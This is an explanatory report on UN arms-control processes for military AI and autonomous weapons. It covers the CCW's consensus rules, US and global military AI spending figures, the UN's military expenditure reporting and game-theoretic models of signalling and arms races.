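# Will States with Large AI Budgets Accept United Nations Limits on Military AI?

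## What would be limited, and how the UN makes arms rules

Governments have debated limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most members of the United Nations want rules for such weapons. In autumn 2026, 163 of the 193 members backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

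Several of the states best able to build these weapons do not want rules that bind them. In November 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, kept the CCW's 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations. The parties settled for two more years of talks, which may or may not produce a binding result, as the legal news service JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists India and Israel, along with the United States and Russia, as military powers that have exploited the procedure of the Geneva talks.

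### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) list command, intelligence, logistics, training, cybersecurity and drones among the uses of military AI. One use that involves no weapon is software that reads sensor data from a helicopter engine and predicts when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it in time. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that many military applications also involve no weapon.

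States disagree about what counts as military. Some use their soldiers only for defence, while others also send them to guard borders, fight organised crime or bring disaster relief. A camera that recognises faces at a checkpoint could therefore count as military AI in one country and police equipment in another. This matters legally because the CCW governs armed conflict. The United Nations text of the convention applies it to situations covered by the Geneva Conventions, and in 2001 the parties extended it to civil wars. A new protocol with the same scope would not cover border policing.

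The close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that many warships carry against missiles, is a long-established autonomous weapon. A sailor switches it to automatic. From then on the gun's radar looks for objects whose speed and course fit a stored description, and the gun fires when one appears, though the crew can still call it off. The definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) turns on exactly this: information from sensors triggers the shot, so the user does not know in advance what the weapon will strike, or precisely when and where. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war.)

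An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, as the UN's disarmament office explains in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A landmine, for example, meets the ICRC's definition. A drone that steers itself but strikes only targets its operator has picked does not, and neither does software that recommends targets to an officer who then decides. Such software may well affect more lives in a war than a ship's gun does, yet a treaty built on this definition would not cover it. The General Assembly took up military AI as a whole only in late 2024, and discussion of a treaty is still almost entirely about autonomous weapons. A state could accept every limit now proposed in Geneva and still keep most of its military AI outside the rules.

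### What the law of war already says

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and attack only fighters and military objects. They must not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Commanders must also take precautions, such as checking what a target is and calling off the attack if the check fails.

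All of this assumes that someone judges each attack. The ICRC argues that a commander who cannot know which target an autonomous weapon will strike has to judge every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That is manageable for a gun that shoots at missiles on the open sea, but very hard for a drone that spends a day over a town looking for vehicles to attack, since a truck that carried ammunition in the morning may carry families in the afternoon.

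Russia contends that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. JURIST reported that most governments at the November conference held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The ICRC agrees with Russia that existing law applies, and believes it already prohibits some autonomous weapons. It still wants a treaty, because general duties leave designers and commanders to work out the limits for themselves. The treaty it proposes would ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people, and would restrict all others by type of target, duration, area and human supervision. Diplomats call this combination of bans and restrictions the two-tier approach.

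### Developing, possessing, deploying, using

A drone that hunts armoured vehicles without an operator could be limited in four ways. A limit on development would forbid a state from designing, training or testing it. A limit on possession would let engineers work on the idea but forbid the armed forces from keeping the finished drones. A limit on deployment would let the armed forces store the drones in a depot but not place them with units in the field. A limit on use would allow all of these activities and forbid only certain attacks, such as those in places where civilians are present.

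A government gives up the most when it accepts limits on development, because it forgoes a weapon before it knows whether the weapon would work or what its rivals have. It must also trust that those rivals have stopped, which is hard to check because much of the work is software. The same image-recognition code can serve a farm robot and a missile, and a setting can be the only difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not. An unlawful attack is easier to detect because it has witnesses and leaves wreckage, although the wreckage seldom shows whether a human approved the shot.

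UN talks mostly concern the use of weapons, and the CCW's history has a lot to do with that. The treaty's full title, given in the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, mentions use but not earlier stages such as development. Its protocol on blinding lasers, summarised in UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, bans using these weapons or transferring them to anyone else, but not building or storing them.

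A ban on use can still discourage development, since few governments will pay for a weapon they may never fire. The ICRC counts the laser protocol among the most effective measures of its kind because states agreed on it before armies had fielded the weapon widely. But a ban discourages development in this way when it covers a whole category of weapon. If a rule requires only that a drone have a supervisor and stay away from towns, governments still have every reason to build the drone. Most of the two-tier proposal consists of such rules, which a large spender could ratify without cutting its budget.

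One duty in existing law applies during development. Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check, while they study, develop or buy a new weapon, whether using it would be unlawful. Each state runs the check itself and need not publish the result.

### Which body decides, and by what vote

Four UN-linked bodies could in principle make a rule on military AI or start the process of making one. They differ in who votes and what effect the vote has.

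| Body | Who decides | Decision rule | What it can produce | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly and its First Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Recommendations; it can also convene a treaty conference | No |
| CCW | 128 parties | Consensus | Binding protocols | Yes, any party |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 members | Consensus | Draft treaties, none since 1996 | Yes, any member |
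| Security Council | 15 members | Nine votes and no veto | Decisions that bind every UN member | Yes, any of the five permanent members |

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn before the full Assembly does. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority on some questions and a simple majority on the rest, and the resolutions on autonomous weapons have easily exceeded both thresholds. But these resolutions create no legal duty. In the 2025 resolution, described in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the Assembly could only call on the CCW's parties to finish their own work.

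The CCW's practice is to decide by consensus, which means that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, many major military states want to keep the autonomous-weapons talks in the CCW and out of the General Assembly because consensus lets them block any outcome that goes against their interests. Many governments defend the practice as a protection of national security. It also ensures that the states a rule most concerns have at least not objected to it. The drawback is that negotiators weaken the text towards what the most reluctant participant will accept.

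Under consensus rules, a state can block an agenda as well as a treaty. In June 2026 Russia suggested holding talks on military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all UN members. The Commission also works by consensus, and earlier that year American opposition to an agenda item on emerging technologies had limited it to informal meetings about its own working methods, according to Just Security.

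The two remaining bodies are unlikely to provide an alternative. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the ban on chemical weapons, but it has produced no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. The Security Council could in theory impose limits on all states, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto, and several of them are the states that limits on military AI would constrain most.

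These bodies produce both binding and non-binding texts. A binding instrument, such as a treaty or protocol, creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. A declaration, code of conduct or set of guidelines creates no legal duties, and a government that ignores one damages its reputation at most. Governments can adopt non-binding texts quickly, without a vote in parliament, and Persi Paoli and colleagues see voluntary norms as a possible foundation for later instruments. A state can also support voluntary norms to avoid a treaty, and its speeches may sound much like those of a state that supports them as a first step.

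### The route of one proposal

Suppose a group of small states wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. They begin by proposing a **resolution** in the First Committee. They win the majority they need, and no single opponent can block it, but the resolution is only a request that states can refuse.

The request goes to the CCW, where the parties must agree on a **mandate**, the text that tells a negotiating group what it may do, by when, and with what kind of result. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol at any time, but opening negotiations on it takes consensus, so this is the first stage at which one state can stop the proposal. That state seldom has to refuse outright, because changing a verb in the mandate is enough. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the expert group's 2023 mandate,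 which was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and left the nature of that instrument open. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the parties wrote "elaborate" instead. Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, regards the result as a process with no clear content.

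If the mandate survives, the chair of the group circulates a **draft text**. Delegates put square brackets around words they dispute and offer alternatives, and one delegation can keep a bracket in place for years. **Adoption** of the finished protocol again takes consensus, so a state that raised no objections during the drafting can still block it on the last day.

After adoption, states mostly lose their vetoes. No state can stop another from joining, but each can stay out and not be bound. A stand-alone treaty would first open for **signature**. By signing, a government signals that it intends to join and agrees not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A CCW protocol skips this step, and each state notifies the UN that it consents to the protocol. Before joining either one, a state needs **ratification** or its domestic equivalent, which in the United States takes two thirds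 of the Senate. A government that negotiates sincerely in Geneva may still fail to get this approval at home.

A CCW protocol **enters into force** six months after the twentieth state consents to it, even if all twenty are small countries, and it binds only the states that have consented. By contrast, the nuclear test ban needs ratification by 44 named states. Several of them have not ratified it, and it is still not in force after thirty years.

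The sponsors could avoid the CCW and ask the General Assembly to convene a conference that decides by majority. No single state could then block the mandate, the draft or the adoption of a treaty, but the treaty would bind only the states that chose to join it. States used this route for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### Able to pay, willing to accept limits

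Two questions about each state therefore need separate answers: whether it can pay for a large military AI programme, and whether it would accept a binding rule.

A state's ability to build military AI comes from money, chips, engineers and an arms industry, and changes slowly. Its willingness to accept limits depends on what it fears, what advantage it expects from the weapon, and whether it trusts rivals to keep their word. That willingness can change with an election. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records that the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. The country had changed administrations between the two votes, but its laboratories had not become weaker.

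A state can also support limits while having very little to give up. Panama, which has no army, was one of seven states that proposed treaty negotiations before the November conference. Its support is no less sincere for that and counts towards a majority, but it does not remove any weapons programme. Opposition does not prove that a state has a programme to protect, either. Burundi, one of the poorest countries in the world, voted with the United States and Russia against the 2025 resolution.

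China's position is less clear. It voted for that resolution and publicly favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but it also has a major military and advanced AI. Just Security expects it to be cautious about moving quickly on anything that would constrain its current military advantages.

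## Who can pay for large military AI programmes, and what UN records show

The UN asks its members to report their military spending every year, but its form has no line for AI. Researchers therefore have to use national budgets and outside estimates to work out which states could pay for a large military AI programme. These sources are fairly reliable for ranking states by total military spending, but they contain little about AI spending except for the United States, which lists some of its AI and drone funding separately.

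### What the United States has asked for

In April 2026 the US administration asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for defence in the 2027 financial year. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, puts $102.5 billion of that under next-generation technology and autonomy. Slightly more than half, $53.6 billion, is for drones and defences against them. Another $46 billion would pay for AI infrastructure: regional computing centres at home and abroad, container-sized units for use in the field, and some facilities that contractors would own and run. The department classifies the details of a $2.4 billion line for "AI-enabled deterrence". The remaining $500 million would apply AI to cyber operations, intelligence reports, factories and maintenance.

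The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that oversees the drone work, received $225.9 million for 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the group's 2027 request at $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, but the two figures cover different things. The $225.9 million was one office's budget, and other parts of the department had their own drone money. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the 2027 request brings all the department's unmanned systems together for the first time, including training and upkeep. Some of the increase is surely new money, but the two totals are not enough to work out how much.

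All this is still a request, and an unusually uncertain one, because the $102.5 billion is part of $350 billion in the budget that depends on reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget laws with a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) calls the department's reliance on it a bet. The remaining $1.1 trillion of the budget would go through the ordinary annual process.

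Money that Congress does grant may also buy less than planned. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. According to a commentary in Defense One (2026), the programme was struggling by 2025 because it had no permanent home or steady funding and Congress was unhappy with its progress. The Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025 and moved the work into the Autonomous Warfare Group.

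### An older estimate for the whole world

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, estimates world military spending on AI at $4.6 billion in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, and forecasts $38.8 billion for 2028. These figures are now largely outdated. The US budget request for 2027 includes $48.9 billion for AI, excluding drones, which is more than the paper forecast for all countries combined in 2028.

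Spending may have grown faster than the forecasters expected, but it is at least as likely that the figures count different things. The white paper took its estimate from another publication and does not explain what the estimate includes. The paper defines AI broadly, covering any system that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, but the estimate may rest on a narrower definition. Nearly all of the $48.9 billion is for computing infrastructure, which a count of AI software or AI-equipped weapons would miss. Relabelling could also account for part of the doubling between 2022 and 2023, because once AI attracts funds, an office has good reason to describe an old image-analysis contract as AI. The difference between $9.2 billion and $48.9 billion therefore should not be treated as a measure of growth.

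### Total military spending in nine states

For the other states usually named as military AI powers, the most reliable figures are for total military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, the highest it has recorded. The nine states below account for about 64 per cent of that. The last column shows which of them had reported their 2024 spending to the UN by July 2025.

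| State | Total in 2025 | Share of world | What to know about the figure | Form filed with the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | 33% | Includes military aid to other states | None |
| China | $336 billion | 12% | SIPRI's estimate | None |
| Russia | $190 billion | 6.6% | SIPRI's estimate; most of the budget is secret | None |
| India | $92.1 billion | 3.2% | Swollen by the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan | None |
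| United Kingdom | $89.0 billion | 3.1% | Down 2 per cent on 2024 | None |
| France | $68.0 billion | 2.4% | Up 1.5 per cent on 2024 | Standardised |
| Israel | $48.3 billion | 1.7% | Leaves out $3.8 billion of American aid | Single figure |
| South Korea | $47.8 billion | 1.7% | Growth went mainly to missile defence and strike forces | Simplified |
| Turkey | $30.0 billion | 1.0% | Nearly double its 2016 level after inflation | Simplified |

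SIPRI does not separate AI from other military spending. Each total is therefore the most a government could be spending on military AI from its defence budget, and the true amount may be a very small part of it. Ranking the nine governments by AI spending alone would be guesswork after first place.

SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending, so the US total includes American money that pays for Israeli weapons. US spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mostly because Congress approved no new aid package for Ukraine. Among the nine, SIPRI marks only the Chinese and Russian figures as estimates. The secret share of Russia's national defence budget rose from about 73 per cent in 2024 to about 79 per cent in 2025.

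Researchers can estimate China's military AI spending by adding up the prices in public tenders from military units and state-owned arms firms that mention AI. The total is a minimum because it leaves out secret contracts, salaries and research inside the state firms. It also depends on what researchers count as AI, such as whether they include "intelligent" maintenance software. Such a study is useful for finding out what kinds of system the Chinese military wants, but comparing its total with an American budget request, which includes data centres and staff, would make China look much poorer than it is.

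A large military budget shows that a state could pay for AI, but not whether it has chosen to. Germany is not among the nine, yet its $114 billion budget exceeds those of six of them. How much a state needs to spend also depends on what it wants AI to do. If every government put one per cent of its military budget into AI, the United States would have $9.5 billion and Turkey $300 million. Turkey's $300 million would not go far towards training its own large models, but it could pay for a good deal of software for small drones. The Belfer Center points out that smaller states can now license models from private firms instead of paying to build them.

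### How the UN collects military budgets

Each February the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) writes to all member states to ask for their military spending in the latest financial year. The 2026 letter set a deadline of 30 April (UNODA, 2026). Only governments may report, and filing is voluntary (UNODA, *Military Expenditure*). An official chooses one of four forms, usually fills it in online, and can add remarks to explain the figures. UNODA then publishes the report in an open database.

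The standardised form, the most detailed, is a grid with a row for each type of spending and a column for each part of the armed forces, such as land, naval and air forces. The rows fall into four groups: personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, and research and development. Procurement has further rows for items such as aircraft, missiles, ships, armoured vehicles, artillery, ammunition and electronics. Research and development has two, one for basic and applied research and one for development and testing. The simplified form keeps the four groups and drops the detail. The single-figure form records one total, and a state without military spending can file a nil report.

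AI has no row because the form sorts spending by the kind of object or activity it pays for, and AI spending falls under nearly all of them. An autonomous drone would probably go under aircraft and its ground station under electronics. Programmers' pay belongs under personnel if they work for the ministry, and rented computing belongs under purchased services. Research and buying are not clearly separate either. An American official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the Pentagon can buy items with research money, though it does not usually buy large numbers of one item that way.

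States also leave much of the detail out of their spending reports. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) reproduces the reports received by July 2025. Australia used the standardised form but entered all of its procurement, about 14 billion Australian dollars, in the row for "other". Israel, which has used AI to pick targets in war, reported only a single total.

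By that date 62 governments had filed, 23 on the standardised form and 23 on the simplified one. UNODA later put the total for 2025 at 66, about a third of the UN's members, up from 58 the year before. The July list does not include the United States, China, Russia, India or the United Kingdom, which together account for well over half of the world's military spending. Four more reports came in after July, so at least one of the five did not file that year.

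Kuwait is among the eight states that filed nil reports, along with Andorra and Liechtenstein, although SIPRI estimates that Kuwait spends about $8 billion a year on its military. Whatever the reason, a state can evidently file a nil report that is wrong by billions of dollars and have it published.

### The ten per cent cut that never came

Governments designed this form for a more ambitious purpose, to help cut military budgets. Article 26 of the UN Charter tells the Security Council to plan for arms regulation so that weapons take as little as possible of the world's resources, and in the 1950s the Soviet Union began to press for direct cuts in military budgets. In 1958 the General Assembly rejected a Soviet proposal that four major powers cut theirs by 10 to 15 per cent. According to a 2019 United Nations history, the disagreement behind the vote was that Western governments would consider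 budget cuts only as part of a wider disarmament programme, while Moscow wanted them on their own.

The Soviet Union tried again in 1973, at a time of better relations with Washington. Resolution 3093 A asked the five permanent members of the Security Council to cut their military budgets by 10 per cent in the next financial year and to give part of the savings to developing countries. The Assembly adopted it by 83 votes to 2, with 38 abstentions. Of the five permanent members, only the Soviet Union voted for it. The other four refused to join the committee that was to distribute the money, and the committee never formally met.

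Their main public objection was about measurement. The United States argued that no standard definition of military spending existed and that nobody could verify the cuts. According to Hansard (1977), the official record of parliamentary debates, the British government said that the resolution ignored the different ways states calculate their budgets and the lack of adequate information about some of them.

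Mexico had anticipated this difficulty. On the same day in 1973, the Assembly adopted resolution 3093 B, a companion text from the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles that asked experts to study how such reductions could work. The experts replied that states would first have to agree on what a military budget contains. A second group designed a reporting form in 1976. A handful of states tested it, none of them from the Eastern bloc, and the Assembly adopted it for general use in December 1980.

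By then governments were also arguing about the form itself. Western governments said they needed reliable, comparable figures before any cuts. The Soviet Union saw the studies as a way to delay cuts, and it refused to report until the end of the Cold War. Each position suited the governments that held it. A state that publishes little can offer a percentage cut with little risk, because outsiders cannot tell whether it has made the cut, and governments that do not want to cut can always ask for better data first.

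The technical problems were still real. Moscow proposed percentage cuts to avoid having to compare budgets in a common currency. But a ten per cent cut is meaningful only if the starting figure is true and the government cannot move spending to another ministry. Experts who reported in 1982 concluded that verification would have to cover soldiers and equipment as well as accounts. They also found exchange rates unsuitable for comparing military budgets, because a dollar buys different amounts of military effort in different countries. By 1985 another group had built price indexes for military goods from a few states' data, and these differed from civilian indexes.

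So the experts largely solved the problem they had been given, but states were no closer to cutting their budgets. The UN's Disarmament Commission spent most of the 1980s on principles for reducing budgets. Towards the end, only one paragraph, on transparency and comparable data, was still in dispute, and the Commission never fully agreed on it. Since 1989 no state has put forward a proposal under the Assembly's agenda item on reducing military budgets, and the form's only purpose is now transparency. A definition of military AI spending would be useful, but this history gives little reason to think that agreeing on one would make a state more willing to spend less.

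### Money outside the defence budget

A state's capacity for military AI can be much larger than its defence budget suggests, mainly because private companies do so much of the work. When a company spends billions on a model and an army pays for access, only the army's fee appears in the defence budget. The Belfer Center describes companies as ahead of governments at nearly every stage, from designing chips to training the largest models. Several leading firms have dropped their bans on military use of their models.

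Data centres are also hard to classify as civilian or military spending. A building full of AI chips can serve a bank and an air force on the same day, and no accounting rule determines what share of its cost is military. Inspectors could in principle count the chips, but a budget analyst sees only the contract, if there is one. The boundary is especially hard to draw in China, where the state's policy of "military-civil fusion" joins civilian AI research to the armed forces and the law obliges companies to cooperate with security agencies on request. An American company, by contrast, may refuse a military contract. That difference may matter more than either country's budget for estimating what a government could use in a crisis.

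States also hide spending within the budget, to different degrees. The United States publishes the amount of its budget line for AI-enabled deterrence but keeps the contents secret. Russia hides even the broad purpose of most of its defence spending, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI receives a large part of the secret money or almost none.

Price differences between countries also make military AI budgets hard to compare. Suppose two ministries each employ 1,000 equally good programmers, one at $150,000 a year and the other at $50,000, and each buys the same imported chips for $100 million. The first spends $250 million and the second $150 million for the same work and chips. Multiplying the second budget by three to correct for wages would give $450 million, which is far too much, because the chips cost both ministries the same. A fair comparison would adjust only the wages, which would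 put both programmes at $250 million. To do this, an analyst needs to know how much of each budget goes to wages, which published totals seldom show.

### One programme, counted five ways

The American drone request shows how much depends on the definition. The Department of War divides its $53.6 billion into five parts:

- $16.85 billion to buy unmanned systems for use in the air, on land and at sea
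- $14.4 billion for defences against other people's drones
- $13.53 billion for "contested logistics", which broadly means supplying forces under attack
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", or machines that operate together
- $4.32 billion for personnel, exercises and support

Rounding aside, these add up to the full amount. An analyst could defend any of the following as the size of the programme.

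| What the analyst counts | Amount requested for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Collaborative autonomy only | $4.5 billion |
| Autonomy and the unmanned systems bought | $21.4 billion |
| Everything except defences against drones | $39.2 billion |
| The whole drone request | $53.6 billion |
| The drone request plus AI computing and projects | $102.5 billion |

The largest figure is about 23 times the smallest, so military AI and autonomy could be 0.3 per cent or 7 per cent of the whole defence request, depending on the figure used. News reports give other figures, partly because some include drone money from elsewhere in the budget. DefenseScoop reports about $70 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, and Bloomberg Government reports $75 billion.

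The right count depends on the question. For a treaty on autonomous weapons, the second row could be too high, because people may remotely pilot many of the drones in the $16.85 billion. The first row could be too low, because some drones bought elsewhere in the request may already carry autonomous software. The last row is the better guide to how well the United States could build such weapons later, because a computing centre bought for intelligence work can also train software for weapons.

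By choosing which count to use, an official can truthfully cite $4.5 billion to reassure other governments or $102.5 billion to impress a rival. On the UN's form, the same money would be spread across the rows for aircraft, electronics, personnel and research, where it could not be identified as AI spending.

### What better reporting could show

For now, the UN's own records do not show which states can pay for large military AI programmes. SIPRI's figures are a better guide, though only to military power in general. But a UN filing is a government's own statement, so a diplomat can quote it back to that government. Turkey's vote in the General Assembly counts as much as America's, so spending data are also one of the few ways to see whose agreement would affect the most weapons.

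The easiest improvement would be for the large spenders missing from the UN records to file reports. For some, this would be mostly clerical work, because they already publish budget documents they could use to fill in the form. SIPRI and UNODA run training sessions on how to do this, and the American documents go into far more detail than the form requires. Reports from China and Russia would add more new information, since outsiders have to estimate even their total military spending.

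States could report AI spending to the UN without a new form. A UN expert group on outer space recommended in 2013 that states report their military space spending, and UNODA now invites them to do so in the remarks attached to their filings. The General Assembly could make the same request for AI. To be useful, the remarks would need to list spending on staff, computing and weapons separately and state whether the AI figure includes remotely piloted drones. They would also need to list payments to private companies for models and data-centre time, so that readers could see how much a ministry relies on capacity it does not own. For secret programmes, a government could report one total with no description, as the United States already does for its $2.4 billion line.

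A state could still leave the remark empty or enter a false number, and Kuwait's nil report suggests that nobody would stop it. Even honest answers would leave out what private firms spend of their own money. Defence ministry accounts don't show that spending, so governments would have to collect the figures from companies before reporting them.

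## What negotiations can and cannot reveal about willingness

A government is willing, as the term is used here, if it would ratify and obey a binding rule provided its main rivals did the same. No government publishes the limits it would accept on autonomous weapons. A few of its officials may know them, but everyone else has to infer them from what its diplomats say and do. Economists call what those officials know private information.

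Asking a government directly does not settle whether it would accept limits. An unwilling government may say it wants a treaty to please voters and allies or to persuade a rival to slow down. A willing one may sound reluctant in order to get better terms. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, describes the general difficulty: nobody can credibly convey private information to listeners who know the speaker has a reason to bluff.

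### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if it has no consequences for the speaker and does not commit the speaker to anything. Most speeches in the First Committee are cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that would harm an unwilling state too much for that state to imitate it. The act need not harm an honest state. For example, a prime minister who promises to resign if the army ever buys a certain weapon loses nothing as long as the army does not buy it.

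Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they break their word, usually by angering voters at home. They sink costs when they take on an immediate expense that does not depend on what happens later, such as mobilising troops in a crisis. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. He noted as a puzzle that the logic against bluffing does not hold in every real case.

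A government could tie its hands on autonomous weapons by making their use a crime under its own law, or sink costs by scrapping drones it had already paid for. Quek adds two more kinds of signal. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the state does, like an annual bill for hosting inspectors. Reducible costs are payments a state makes now and recovers if it keeps its word, like a deposit with a third party. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more believable even when they were low, while the other three kinds helped only when they were high, so a token contribution to a UN fund would probably convince nobody.

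Fearon's model deals mainly with threats, and promises of restraint are harder to make believable. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives several reasons. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but they have less reason to punish one who breaks a promise to an adversary. Giving up weapons may also expose a state to a third country, so even honest states hesitate to do it. And a state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to cooperate until it does. In Yoder's example, American observers could learn little from China's cooperation in the early 2000s, because a hostile China would also have cooperated while it was weak. The same doubt applies to any state that trails in military AI and calls for limits on it.

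Intentions can also change after a state has signalled them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure rivals about very powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that a country's decision-makers change, and so do their aims. As a small example, the United States switched from supporting to opposing a resolution on military AI between 2024 and 2025. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but see some value in regular contact because it keeps the evidence up to date.

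### Why governments that want restraint may still arm

Cheap talk is not always worthless, and the best-known argument for this in the study of arms races comes from two economists. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, imagine two governments that decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Building has a cost, c, which covers money, politics and conscience, and which only the government itself knows. A government that builds alone gains an advantage worth µ. A government that refrains while its rival builds suffers a loss of d. The payoffs to one government are:

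| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Government builds** | −c | µ − c |
| **Government refrains** | −d | 0 |

A government's private cost is its "type". The two governments' costs are independent draws from a range that both sides know. Even the highest cost is below d, so every type would rather build than be the only one without the weapon. A government whose cost is above µ likes mutual restraint best, while one whose cost is below µ builds regardless of what its rival does. If µ is small, few governments are of this aggressive type.

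An invented example shows how little aggression it takes to start a race. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, with d = 10 and µ = 0.4. Five per cent of possible governments then always build, and the other 95 per cent would prefer that nobody did. A government that expects its rival to build with probability p will itself build if its cost is below (1 − p)µ + pd. With p at 5 per cent, that threshold is 0.88, and 11 per cent of possible governments fall below it. The rival can make the same calculation, so p rises to 11 per cent, which raises the threshold to 1.46 and the share that builds to 18 per cent. Further rounds of reasoning raise the share to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Both governments are then certain to build, although there was a 90 per cent chance that both would have preferred that neither did.

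The spiral continues until every type of government arms whenever F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of types with costs up to c. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. If governments with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails, and some governments can refrain from arming even without talks, provided that µ is small.

### What talk can change

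Suppose the two governments can each announce "hawk" or "dove" before they decide. Every government wants its rival to refrain, so one would expect them all to say "dove" and nobody to learn anything. That can happen. But Baliga and Sjöström prove that, if µ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing) in which the announcements carry information:

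- Governments with the lowest costs say "dove" and build anyway.
- Governments with slightly higher costs say "hawk". They refrain if the rival also said "hawk" and build if it said "dove".
- The remaining governments, nearly all of them when µ is very small, say "dove". They refrain if the rival said "dove" and build if it said "hawk".

Saying "hawk" provokes most rivals into building, but it also lets a government know exactly what its rival will do next. Governments between the peaceful and aggressive extremes value this most, because they mainly want to match the rival. The most determined builders lie and say "dove", because that leaves more of their rivals unarmed. Peaceful governments also say "dove", and accept the risk of meeting a liar as long as liars are rare. Once the middle group has identified itself by saying "hawk", the spiral stops among the governments that say "dove",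 because the middle governments are no longer there to carry it from the aggressive ones to the peaceful ones.

Without talk, an arms race is certain whenever the multiplier condition holds, but in this equilibrium it is never certain, and its probability falls almost to zero as µ approaches zero. However, µ has to be very small before an arms race becomes that unlikely. With the invented figures above, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give only a 44 per cent chance that neither government builds. If µ is so small that only one government in a thousand would always build, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

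The historical cases include both insincere and sincere commitments to restraint. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, and Hitler did not intend to respect it. The American and Soviet test ban of 1963 may have been sincere on both sides. Anyone reading UN speeches has the same difficulty judging sincerity, because in the model the most peaceful governments and the most determined builders use the same word. Talk can still make a race less likely, even if listeners cannot tell which governments sincerely want peace.

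### From two governments to many

Several of the model's conditions seem doubtful among UN members. With more than two players, each government has more rivals to fear. If each of the nine military powers compared earlier had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of being determined to build, independently of the others, each would face a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the other eight was determined to build. A third state can also disrupt signals between two others. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, finds that when a third party protects a weaker state, too much power on its side can make credible signalling impossible and war more likely.

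The model also assumes that every government can answer a rival's weapon with one of its own, but most UN members could not do so with advanced military AI. Their preferences are often fairly well known too, and Baliga and Sjöström point out that the spiral requires doubt on both sides. Panama's speeches may affect the politics of a treaty, but only talks among the large spenders can calm an arms race between Washington and Beijing.

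The hardest condition for those states to meet is that µ, the value of a lead, be small. If a lead is worth more than the weapon costs, each side does best to build the weapon, whatever the other side does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talk alone does not solve it. In 2017 President Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes this remark to illustrate how large the prize in such a race can seem. A government that believed it would have a very large µ. By contrast, the advantage from a slightly better gun for shooting down missiles may be small enough for talk to help.

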